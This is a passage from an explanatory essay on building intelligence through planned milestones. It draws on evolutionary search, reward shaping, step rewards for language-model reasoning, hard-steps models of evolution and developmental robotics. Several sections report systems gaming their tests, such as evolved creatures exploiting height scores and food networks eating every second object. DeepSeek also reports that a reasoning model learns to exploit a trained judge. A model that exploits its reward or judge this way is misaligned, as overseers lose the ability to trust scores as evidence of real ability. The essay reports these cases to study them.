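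The experiment scored every candidate by its resemblance to the finished picture, so it also did not test a planned list of milestones. A designer who knew the skull's ancestry could have rewarded a crescent first and a doughnut later, but that ancestry was known only after someone had found the skull. The result does count against choosing milestones by their resemblance to the goal, such as rewarding a machine for slightly better conversation at every stage. Stanley's own example from evolution is the flatworm, an ancestor of ours that was not especially intelligent but had a body with matching left and right sides. Someone listing milestones towards human intelligence in advance would probably not have included such an animal.

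### The same skull, built differently

Even successful runs re-evolved the image with a larger network than the original, usually several times larger for the two simplest targets. Scoring images by their resemblance to the target rewards small local repairs, and each repair adds a little to the network.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied this with a stronger search method, gradient descent. They rearranged Picbreeder's skull network into regular layers without changing what it calculated, replaced its connection strengths with random ones, and trained it to draw the skull. Gradient descent reached the target where evolution had failed, and its skull looked the same as the original. However, it also failed when the researchers kept the network's original arrangement.

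Drawing each neuron's activity as a picture shows how such a network builds the skull. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. Separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the intermediate pictures are an irregular patchwork, and the two sides match only in the final layer.

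Adjusting a single connection in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while the same kind of adjustment in the other network distorts the picture and breaks its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of structure "fractured", because the network stores one idea, such as the shape of a cheek, in several unconnected places, and "entangled", because changing one feature disturbs others.

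They think the order of discovery explains much of this. The skull's lineage became symmetrical first, then came to resemble a face, and only later a skull, so each new feature built on the earlier ones. Selection may also have contributed, because a Picbreeder image had descendants only if people liked its variations, which favours networks that change in sensible ways. Gradient descent towards a single picture does not favour such networks.

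This partly supports using milestones, because it suggests that learning basic things first makes later learning easier. But Kumar and colleagues doubt that people could plan the order. They ask, for example, whether toasters should come before ovens, and point out that a full curriculum would involve billions of such decisions.

They also suspect that large language models have fractured structures. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but in all three attempts it counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. It may have learned one general way to add, or just separate methods for more kinds of object, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

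Extrapolating from a skull to a language model is a big step. A network trained on one picture gains nothing from learning that skulls in general are symmetrical, but a language model is trained on text in which the same regularities recur in many contexts. Kumar and colleagues, who present their idea as a hypothesis, accept that more data might produce unified structures and propose training a network on many skulls to test this.

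### Passing the test without the ability

The gradient-trained network passed a perfect test of drawing one skull but learned little that would help it draw another. Evolutionary algorithms often exploit a test far more crudely. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers whose algorithms did this.

Peter Krcah built on Karl Sims's simulated creatures and wanted to evolve jumping. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some creatures did jump, but others evolved into tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground, so that a tower would have to lift its base. Scores rose almost tenfold, but the winners were long poles with a heavy top that kicked their base off the ground and swung it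 high into the air as they toppled.

The other story involves learning, so it is closer to a milestone of intelligence. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which objects were edible in every generation so that evolution could not build the answer in. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The program had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by eating every second object. This strategy stopped working when the researchers randomised the order.

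Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often this happens. But they think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

In both cases the researchers noticed the problem and could correct the test. The jumping test's flaw was easy to see, because the pole fell over instead of jumping. The food test was harder to diagnose, because the scores were right and someone had to look inside the networks to find out why. A designer who rewards "understands simple sentences" or "plans ahead" will have to do the same kind of checking on much larger systems and get it right at every milestone, since later training builds on whatever the system actually learned.

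### Rewards that cancel out

In reinforcement learning, designers can reward milestones as well as the final goal. This is called reward shaping, and it can easily go wrong. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot footballer that should score goals. Goals are rare at first, so the designer adds a reward for getting the ball. If a goal is worth 1 point and getting the ball 0.1, a robot that gets the ball and scores earns 1.1 points. A robot that gets the ball 20 times, letting it go each time, earns 2 points without shooting.

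Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add such rewards safely. The designer gives every situation *s* a number *Φ*(*s*), called its potential, which expresses how promising it looks. When an action *a* takes the robot from situation *s* to situation *s′*, it receives an extra reward of

*F*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *γΦ*(*s′*) − *Φ*(*s*)

where *γ* is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The robot is therefore paid for a gain in potential and charged for a loss.

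If *γ* = 1 and the potential is 0.1 while the robot has the ball and 0 otherwise, getting the ball adds 0.1 to the reward and losing it subtracts 0.1. The robot that gets and loses the ball 20 times ends up with a total of 0. The robot that scores a goal gets 0.1 for the ball, loses 0.1 when the episode ends, and keeps its 1 point for the goal.

The same thing happens with any potential. When we add up the extra rewards over an episode, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. After *T* steps, only the ends remain:

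total extra reward = *γ*ᵀ*Φ*(last situation) − *Φ*(first situation)

If the last situation has potential 0, the added rewards sum to −*Φ*(first situation), whatever the robot did in between. Every strategy's total changes by the same amount, so the best strategy stays the best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other kind of added reward, except one that only rescales the original rewards, may change which strategy is best. For a particular task, other additions can be harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out which ones.

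A designer can turn a list of milestones into a potential by letting *Φ* be the number of milestones reached. The theorem then guarantees that collecting milestones can't become more rewarding than reaching the goal, but it doesn't guarantee that the milestones help. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common learning methods, rewards based on a potential have exactly the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each situation is. Bad milestones therefore give the learner bad starting estimates, which it has to unlearn.

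In the maze with the dead end, suppose the potential rises by 1 for every metre closer to the exit. Driving into the dead end immediately gains 8 points, while driving the first 10 metres of the real route loses 10 points because they lead away from the exit. The real route is still the best strategy, but a learner that explores too little may never discover this.

The formula also shows why shaping can't help the evolutionary search in that maze. If every trial ends with potential 0, shaping changes every candidate's total by the same amount, so it doesn't affect selection among whole trials. If a trial instead stops when time runs out, and the robot keeps the potential of its final position, the extra reward equals how much closer the robot got to the exit, which is the same deceptive score as before.

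Finally, safe shaping does not correct a flawed reward for the final goal. If a system can earn that reward by a trick, the trick may be the best strategy, and safe shaping will preserve it.

### Rewarding each step of reasoning

Developers of language models face the same choice when they train models to reason. A model solves a maths problem in written steps. The developer can reward only a correct final answer, or treat each step as a small milestone and reward every correct one.

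*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, found that training a judge on the steps of solutions worked better than training it only on final answers. People labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions as correct or not, and the researchers trained one judge on these labels and another only on whether final answers were right. Each judge then picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem in a set of competition problems. The judge trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the judge trained on answers. A likely reason is that a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a judge trained only on answers will learn to rate that reasoning highly.

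This experiment tested how well the judges choose between finished solutions. It did not use them to train the model that writes the solutions. Training would be a harder test of a judge, because the model can learn to write whatever the judge rates highly.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried step rewards while developing its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (2025) but abandoned them. Its report lists three problems. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it's hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels were not good enough and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, when a trained model acts as judge, the model it is judging learns to exploit it, so the developers have to keep retraining the judge. DeepSeek still found such judges useful for ranking finished answers, which is consistent with Lightman's result.

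DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, by rewarding only correct final answers and a required format, not intermediate steps. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from about 16% to 71%. It could learn from these sparse rewards because the pretrained model already solved some problems. Step rewards help most on problems that a model never solves.

In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Amrith Setlur and colleagues rewarded individual steps without human labels. They scored each step by how much it changed the chance that another model, continuing from there, would reach the correct answer. This closely resembles potential-based shaping, with the chance of success as the potential. They reported that reinforcement learning was five to six times more sample-efficient than with rewards for answers alone. The designer doesn't have to define a good step but must be able to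 check the final answer, and some of the continuations have to succeed.

Rewarding only final answers doesn't work for mathematical proofs, which have no final number to check. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in late 2025, DeepSeek returned to judging the reasoning, though it had earlier given up on rewarding individual steps. It trained a model to grade each proof as a whole and used the grades as rewards, with further checks on whether the faults the model reported were real.

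### Keeping a goal and keeping variety

Searching without a goal, as novelty search does, avoids misleading planned rewards but also fails easily. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive off into empty space. Novelty search then solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always stop somewhere new outside without learning anything about corridors. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, with 2 successes.

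Novelty search can work even when there are a large number of possible behaviours. When Lehman and Stanley recorded a robot's position 200 times per trial instead of once, there were vastly more ways to be different, yet novelty search still solved the walled maze about as quickly. It fails when it is easy to behave differently without learning anything useful. That is a serious concern for general intelligence, since a machine that writes text can produce endless new nonsense.

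One response is to reward novelty and progress together. A student project, *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty*, reports that in mazes without outer walls, this worked better than either reward alone. Quality-diversity methods go further and keep the best candidate of each kind. In a maze, the program could divide the floor into squares and keep the fastest robot to reach each one. A robot that stops in the southern corridor then competes only with others that stop there, so a robot in the dead end can't displace it by being closer to the exit. Quanta Magazine describes how such a method helped a six-legged robot adapt its walk after losing a leg. The robot had many gaits to choose from, so it could look for one that still worked.

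Stanley, Lehman and three colleagues at Uber applied a similar idea to video games in an algorithm called Go-Explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to collect keys and avoid traps in an underground labyrinth, and points are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no progress. Go-Explore saves every new combination of location and possessions it reaches, along with the actions that led there. It repeatedly picks a saved situation, explores at random from it and saves anything new. If it finds a faster route to a saved situation, it replaces the old route. It beat the human world record without any reward for collecting keys or getting closer to the end.

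These methods spare the designer from listing the milestones in order, but someone still has to decide which differences count. In the maze, this choice can be rough. When Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into just 16 squares and treated all robots in the same square as identical, novelty search took about three times as long but still found the exit. When they instead described each robot only by its distance from the exit, so that robots in opposite corners could count as the same, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. It's easy to guess that position matters in a maze, but to evolve general intelligence, a designer would need to know which differences between two unintelligent machines are worth preserving.

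## Do we know what the milestones of intelligence were?

Evolution and child development both produce intelligence from something unintelligent, so a designer could look for milestones in the order in which abilities appeared in either one. Several researchers have proposed such orders, which partly agree. But the evolutionary orders all draw on a single history, and nobody could study that history if it had not led to intelligence.

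### What took evolution longest

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, based his plan for AI on evolution's timetable. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he dated single cells to about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates to about 550 million, the immediate predecessors of the great apes to 18 million, and humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million. By these dates, 84% of the time since the first cells had passed before vertebrates appeared, and the evolution from the apes' predecessors to humans took less than half a percent.

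Brooks concluded that reasoning, language and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once a creature can move around in a changing world and sense enough of it to survive. He therefore wanted to build sensing and movement first. His robots began with a control layer for avoiding obstacles, and he added layers for wandering and exploring once the earlier ones worked. He later worked on a humanoid robot called Cog.

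Most of the time before fish, however, had little to do with sensing and movement. Cells were acquiring photosynthesis, nuclei and the ability to form larger bodies. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, notes that engineers don't need to design multicellularity because they already have computers. Nervous systems are at least 560 million years old, and the stretch from the apes' predecessors to humans is still less than 3% of that time. So the last part was quick, but this only implies that it was easy if evolution takes longer over harder steps, which isn't always true.

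### Five proposed sequences

Max Bennett, an AI entrepreneur, proposed a more detailed list in *A Brief History of Intelligence* (2023). In his account, early worm-like animals could steer towards food and away from danger. Early vertebrates learned by trial and error, early mammals could imagine an action before taking it, early primates could work out what others knew and wanted, and humans added speech.

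*Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) lists milestones that are changes in how information flows through the nervous system rather than new abilities. A hydra has a diffuse net of nerves and no brain. A flatworm has a brain that collects information from the senses and sends out commands, and the information flows mostly in one direction. In an insect's brain, information also flows back through loops, so the information can stay active long enough for the insect to connect events separated in time. Vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, have many of these loops working in parallel and affecting one another. Human brains can also represent their own flow of information and change it to suit a task.

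The table adds two older proposals that Barron and colleagues review, one by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and one by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka.

| Proposal | First | In between | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Sensing and moving | – | Reasoning, language, expert knowledge |
| Dennett | Adapting only by natural selection | Learning from reward; trying out actions in the mind | Language and learning from others |
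| Ginsburg and Jablonka | Learning with the help of nerves | Simple associations; unlimited associations; imagination | Symbols |
| Bennett | Steering | Trial and error; imagining actions; understanding other minds | Speech |
| Barron and colleagues | Nerve net | Central brain; feedback loops; parallel loops | A brain that can change its own information flow |

Dennett, Ginsburg and Jablonka, and Bennett all put learning from experience before imagination, and imagination before language. But this agreement isn't strong evidence, because they were all describing the same history and all ended it with humans. Barron and colleagues also warn that such lists favour whatever people find striking about themselves. Their own list isn't final either, since *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, from late 2025, analyses the earliest steps with a different theory of how biological structures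 become more complex.

A more practical problem is that a list of abilities can miss changes that only later lead to new ones. Barron and colleagues think the transitions they describe mainly made brains more efficient, and may not have given a lineage any new ability at the time. Feedback loops, for example, save energy by letting an animal use the same neurons several times instead of growing more of them. The first animals with such loops may have behaved just like their relatives, but only their descendants could evolve certain kinds of memory. A designer who scored only behaviour would have had no reason to keep the loops.

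A designer also can't tell from the name of an ability which mechanism to select. If the designer rewards "imagining an action before taking it", a machine may pass the test with memorised responses, much as the networks that were supposed to recognise poison passed theirs by eating every second object.

### What infants learn first

Childhood is easier to study than evolution because psychologists can watch it happen many times. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children build their understanding in four stages by acting on the world. In his account, they learn mainly through their senses and movements until about the age of two. Then they begin to use words and other symbols. They reason logically about concrete things from about seven, and about abstract ideas too from about eleven.

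One of Piaget's early milestones is knowing that a hidden object still exists. He found that babies younger than about eight months don't search for a toy after someone covers it with a cloth, and concluded that they don't yet know it is still there.

Elizabeth Spelke and other supporters of the core-knowledge view think infants start with built-in systems for dealing with objects, other agents, number and space. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards like a drawbridge, with a box behind it. The babies looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the hidden box than when it stopped at the box. This suggests they expected the box to be there, even though babies that age do not yet search for hidden objects. Critics replied that babies may look longer for simpler reasons, such as preferring a movement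 they have already seen many times.

The two views imply different milestones. On Piaget's view, a designer should give the machine a body, let it handle things, and treat knowing that hidden objects still exist as a milestone it has to reach. On the core-knowledge view, the designer should build in a way of representing objects and start training from the next milestone. If Spelke is right about the drawbridge result, a test that rewards searching for a hidden toy may mostly measure the ability to plan a reach.

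The developmental psychologist Gopnik gives a reason to be careful with early goals of any kind. In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, she describes childhood as a protected period in which children can search broadly before they have to pursue goals efficiently. Across many species, longer childhoods tend to come with more intelligent and flexible adults. This is only a correlation, but if her explanation is right, a tight schedule of rewarded milestones might remove the exploration that makes childhood useful.

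Whichever view is right, a newborn already has a human brain. The order in which babies learn can help a designer who has built something like that brain, but it is little help in producing one.

### A branching history

In a 2017 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly objected to picturing evolution as a ladder from fish to reptiles, mammals and people, because every living species has been evolving for equally long. In that sense, a cockroach is as evolved as a human. Kelly doesn't think animals can be ranked by intelligence either. Squirrels remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which people can't do, and nobody has found a measure that puts a parrot, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla in a single order.

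We can still ask in what order our own ancestors acquired their abilities, but living animals are unreliable stand-ins for those ancestors. A lizard, for example, is a distant cousin of ours, and its brain has had as long to change since our last common ancestor as ours has.

In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020), Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen made a related criticism of the popular idea that the human brain consists of a reptile's brain with an emotional layer and then a rational layer on top. All vertebrates have the same basic brain regions, which evolution has enlarged, shrunk and reorganised in different lineages. So a designer who perfects a machine's reflexes and then adds reasoning without changing them isn't copying evolution. The method might still work, but it needs another justification.

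Even an accurate history would mix necessary steps with accidental ones. The layered cortex of mammals may not be a necessary step, since Barron and colleagues point out that in birds, a region organised in clusters of cells probably does an equivalent job. They also argue that feedback loops become powerful only in a brain that is already centralised. That may be true of animals, but engineers can build a network with such loops directly, as Elman did for his experiments with artificial sentences.

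### Every observer finds that intelligence evolved

Bats and dolphins have sonar, so sonar probably isn't extremely hard to evolve. If it were, we would not expect to find it on Earth. Shulman points out that the same reasoning fails for intelligence, because observers always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. This observation selection effect would hold even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced intelligence.

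Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if tails, a thousand. You know this and discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the people who exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so heads now has a probability of 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that many people exist. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you see your room number. Seeing the number cancels that advantage, so heads and tails are then equally likely.

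Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, because there would then be vastly more observers like us. If we start out undecided between easy evolution and the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ case, easy evolution becomes about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the alternative, and no discovery in biology would change that. However, under the same assumption we must also be certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if we thought this at all possible beforehand. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, at least if we compare ourselves only with other intelligent beings.

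Whitmire takes a third position, rejecting the premise that our existence is uninformative. According to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), he argues that we should ask how probable life on Earth was under each hypothesis before it appeared, even though we now know that it did. On this approach, life on Earth is evidence that life starts easily. If he is right, the same reasoning would presumably apply to intelligence.

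Philosophers haven't settled this, but a designer can use some evidence even if the self-sampling view is right, because the selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, not that it evolved in other branches or when it evolved.

### Crows and octopuses

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large brains and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

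Octopuses and crows evolved to be clever, although our existence did not require it. If evolving that kind of cleverness from a worm took extraordinary luck, it probably wouldn't have happened several times on one planet. This is the best evidence that evolution can complete at least one part of the route to intelligence without such luck.

But the luck may have come earlier. All these animals inherited nerves from their common ancestor, and perhaps also some less visible feature that made large brains possible. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but always with the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which the common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom worried that nervous systems might have been very hard to evolve, because they had evolved only once. More recent evidence reduces this worry a little, since nervous systems may have evolved at least twice, according to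 Barron and colleagues.

The luck may also have come later. No animal other than our close relatives has come near human intelligence, so we can't use convergence to judge how hard it is to get from intelligence like a crow's to intelligence like a person's. The lack of other examples isn't strong evidence that this step is hard, however, because the first species to become this intelligent may prevent others from following. Humans, for example, may have helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction.

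Similar behaviour also doesn't imply a similar design. Chess programs beat people at chess, but nobody can turn one into a general intelligence by making it bigger. The design of a crow's brain might likewise work well for a crow but be impossible to extend to human-level thought.

### Carter's hard steps

The other evidence comes from timing. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. He saw no reason why the time biology needs to produce intelligence should be close to the time a star burns. If intelligence usually takes much less time, we should have appeared much earlier. If it usually takes far more, it never evolves on almost all planets, and on the few where it does, it probably appears late in the star's life. Carter preferred the second explanation and concluded that our evolution included one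 or two "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than the time available.

The mathematics is short. Suppose that *n* steps must happen in order, each with a small constant chance per year, *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on. The chance that all of them have happened by time *t* is about

*λ*₁ × *λ*₂ × … × *λ*ₙ × *t*ⁿ / *n*!

Now take only the planets where all the steps happened within the habitable lifetime *T*. To find the share of them that had finished by time *t*, we divide the formula for *t* by the same formula for *T*. The *λ*s cancel, which leaves

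(*t*/*T*)ⁿ

The timing therefore gives information about how many hard steps there were, but none about how improbable each one was.

The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. On average, the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. If we hear only about burglars who succeed, the three hardest locks each seem to take about a quarter of an hour. Shulman and Bostrom add that this would be true even of a lock that takes a million years on average.

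Later research suggests that Earth will become uninhabitable in about a billion years, long before the Sun burns out, so about 80% of the habitable period is over. With one hard step, 80% of the planets that ever produce intelligence would have done so by this point. With four steps it would be 41%, with seven 21%, and with twenty only 1%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider more than about seven hard steps unlikely. That limit is approximate, since ten steps would still give 11%, but the model rules out hundreds of steps.

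In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) gives the average time of step *m* out of *n* as *mT*/(*n* + 1), where *T* is the total time available. With four steps in 5.5 billion years, the averages are 1.1, 2.2, 3.3 and 4.4 billion years, and the last is close to when humans appeared.

This weakens Brooks's argument, which treats a short interval in his timetable as evidence of an easy step. If the last hard step was the one that produced human thought, observers would appear soon after it however improbable it was, and most of the waiting would have come before it. If there were four hard steps in total, the chance that another one also fell in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from the chimpanzees' is only about 0.4%.

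### Were there any hard steps?

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues question Carter's starting assumption that little would have delayed us if intelligence were easy to evolve. They argue that conditions on Earth delayed us. For example, if the early Earth had too little oxygen for animals to live, animals could not appear until the environment changed, and such changes take geological amounts of time. Intelligence could then have been likely to evolve, but only late. The researchers don't claim to have disproved hard steps, only to have a testable alternative.

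They also question the main reason for calling a step hard, which is that it happened only once. Evidence of other occurrences may have disappeared. The journal version of *A reassessment* gives the example of *Paulinella*, an amoeba that acquired its own photosynthetic structures from bacteria about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did. Biologists know of only three such species. If those species had lived a billion years ago and died out, we would probably think this had happened only once.

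Watson accepts that environmental delays matter but still thinks there were hard steps. Oxygen, for instance, became abundant hundreds of millions of years after bacteria began to produce it. Adding such delays to the model reduces his estimate from between three and six hard steps to two or three. His best candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and perhaps the origin of complex cells. He also thinks hard steps are the simplest explanation for why we see no other civilisations.

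The two sides make different predictions about planets around other stars. Watson expects astronomers to find atmospheres like the early Earth's but probably none like its later, oxygen-rich ones. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, we should find the full range if there are no hard steps. The question remains open. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) says that criticism by Mills and colleagues has weakened a well-known model of how civilisations spread through space, while *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) focuses on two possible bottlenecks, the genetic code and symbolic language.

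### Which steps would matter to a designer

For a designer, which steps were hard matters more than how many there were. If Watson's candidates are right, evolution needed great luck, but an engineer doesn't need the same luck, because a computer runs without photosynthesis or complex cells. If Mills and colleagues are right, the slow part was preparing the planet, and an engineer can skip that too. Both views are compatible with a smooth path from simple nervous systems to human intelligence, though neither shows that one exists. Shulman suggests that if the hard steps came early and few came shortly before humans, AI at the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee might be followed by human-level AI with little warning.

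The discouraging possibility is that the design of brains included a hard step. The journal version of *A reassessment* compares eight published lists of hard steps, and all eight include the origin of humans or something equivalent, such as human intelligence or civilisation. Only one includes animal intelligence. Most of the lists therefore have no hard step between the worm and the ape, where most of the milestones proposed by Bennett and others lie, but all of them have one at the end. The lists may be wrong, especially if humans only seem unique because our closest rivals died out, and none of them identifies the mechanism that would have been so hard to evolve.

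A planned sequence would fail at such a gap unless the designer had a better way to cross it than random variation. As in the search for ten components, the one stretch without a milestone would take almost all the time.

The step might still be easier for people than for evolution. Evolution never produced supersonic flight or usable nuclear reactors, while engineers working from theory produced both within a few decades. But that approach works only if engineers understand the problem well enough to have a theory.

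Evolution could also fail in a way that its timing on Earth can't reveal. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that only a rare type can be extended to human-level intelligence. The first type to appear fills the available niches and keeps out the others. On planets that start with the wrong type, animals could become as clever as crows but never get further. On planets that start with the right type, history would look like ours, with no suspicious delay. Engineers might likewise build a machine that passes every early milestone on a design that can't be extended, although they, unlike evolution, could discard the design and start again.

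## What have projects built on developmental stages achieved?

Researchers can observe a child's development directly, unlike the evolution of intelligence, and since the 1990s several projects have tried to take a machine through similar stages. They have produced robots that learned to look, point and grasp, and detailed plans for the later stages, but none has taken a machine from the early stages to the later ones.

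### Robots with an infancy

Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein began building Cog, a robot with a head, torso and arms but no legs, at MIT in 1993. Dennett, who worked with the team, explained in 1994 that Cog would be adult in size but would begin with a long artificial infancy, learning from experience. There was no fixed list of tests, but roughly, Cog would first learn to control its eyes and arms and later to deal with people.

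The robot Cog used one skill to learn another. In 1996 Matthew Marjanović, Brian Scassellati and Matthew Williamson described how it first learned which eye movement would bring an object to the centre of its view. It then pointed at an object, saw where its hand had ended up, and used what it knew about eye movements to work out how far the arm had missed. It used these errors to correct its pointing without a human teacher.

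Other members of the team got Cog to turn a crank and worked on getting it to recognise what a person was paying attention to. But these were mostly separate demonstrations, and the team never combined them into one robot that developed in stages. MIT retired Cog in the early 2000s.

In *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (2001), Juyang Weng and colleagues proposed that programmers write a general learning program before a robot's "birth", without knowing which tasks it would later face. Teachers would then choose the tasks, as they do for children. Weng's robot SAIL learned to find its way along corridors after people had pushed it through them. The proposal helped to establish developmental robotics, in which researchers try to make robots acquire abilities in a sequence modelled on that of infants. But it left teachers to work out what the milestones should be.

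James Law, Patricia Shaw and colleagues followed an infant's timetable more closely in *A Psychology Based Approach for Longitudinal Development in Cognitive Robotics* (2014). They used iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child. At first they held back most of its abilities, then released them in an order based on studies of babies:

1. The robot moves only its eyes. When a random movement brings an object to the centre of its view, it stores the link between that movement and the place where the object had appeared.
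2. It begins to move its head. Because it can already find an object with its eyes, it can learn how each head movement changes what it sees.
3. It moves its arms at random. When a hand comes into view, the robot looks at it and links the arm's position to the direction of its gaze.
4. It reaches. Looking at an object now brings up an arm position that puts the hand near it.
5. It grasps and handles objects, and remembers what it saw and felt before and after each action, so that it can try the action again elsewhere.

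This order lets the robot find each part of the solution separately, as with Simon's faulty safe, instead of searching through every combination of eye, head and arm positions.

The robot progressed from random movements to reaching for objects and handling them in simple ways. This is one of the most complete successes for planned stages in robotics, but it covers only part of what a baby learns in its first year. The designers could plan the order because they knew how the robot's joints and cameras fit together. They had no comparable knowledge of the steps between grasping a cup and understanding a sentence.

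### A map without a route

A group of AI researchers met at the University of Tennessee in 2009 to plan a route to human-level artificial general intelligence. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) report in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that the group had neither a clear starting point nor an agreed goal, because existing approaches all started from different places. They decided to follow human development from birth to adulthood.

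They drew a map with Piaget's four stages along one side and three ideas from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky along the other. Vygotsky emphasised what children learn from other people and from cultural tools such as books. They placed seven scenarios on the map according to how much development each seemed to require.

| Scenario | What the machine would have to do |
|---|---|
| Video games | Learn unfamiliar games from the picture, the sound and the score |
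| Preschool | Play, build and talk in a real or simulated preschool |
| Reading | Work through the school reading curriculum and pass its tests |
| Stories and scenes | Turn a story into pictures, or describe a film in words |
| School | Attend a high school class through a simulated character |
| Coffee | Enter a stranger's home and make coffee |
| Employment | Learn most of the jobs that people do for pay |

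The map implies a rough order of difficulty, but Adams and colleagues chose not to put the underlying abilities in sequence. Developmental roboticists usually want perception and movement to come before language and reasoning, while researchers who build systems on logic often start with language and reasoning. Any fixed order would have favoured one approach, and Adams and colleagues wanted researchers from both to cooperate.

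This made the map more useful for comparing systems than for training one. The school scenario lets hidden human assistants do the machine's speech recognition, so that researchers can work on later abilities before anyone has solved the earlier ones. The group also recognised that a bundle of many narrow programs could pass a long list of tests, and hoped to discourage this by choosing broad families of tasks and testing the ability to learn.

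Adams and colleagues gave only a handful of example tasks, for a few of the scenarios. Most of the tasks and the metrics for scoring them still had to be created, and the group called on other researchers to help. The group had worried that even Pong, a very simple table tennis video game, might be too hard to start with. In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, without going through anything like an infancy, and it played Pong better than a professional human tester. This was progress on one of the scenarios, but the program had to learn each game from scratch, so it did not meet the scenario's main requirement of general learning.

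### Language first

*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015), by Tomas Mikolov, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni at Facebook, proposed a learner without a body, living in a simulated world made of text. A teacher program would set it tasks and give it rewards, and the learner would act by sending written commands. It would first learn to produce the right commands, then to move around and find things, and then to combine these skills in longer tasks. Eventually it would work with people.

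Like Turing, they wanted a pupil that could follow instructions as well as learn from rewards. But the pupil first had to learn the language, starting with only a stream of signals and an occasional reward.

Rosa and Feyereisl, who were planning a visual world for GoodAI's own learner, saw another difficulty with using only text. Designers know less about how a text-only learner will represent the world, so they may find it harder to judge which tasks are easy for it. In a visual world, pattern-recognition tasks fall into a natural order of complexity.

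The Facebook researchers released a training environment called CommAI-env, and later a simplified set of tasks as the first lessons in a curriculum intended to lead to general intelligence. In these tasks, the learner works with strings of characters and simple grammars. Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017), in *General AI Challenge Round One*, considered the tasks easy for an educated person but "tremendously complex" for a learner with no prior knowledge and few rewards. GoodAI therefore wrote simpler tasks to come before them.

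### GoodAI's school

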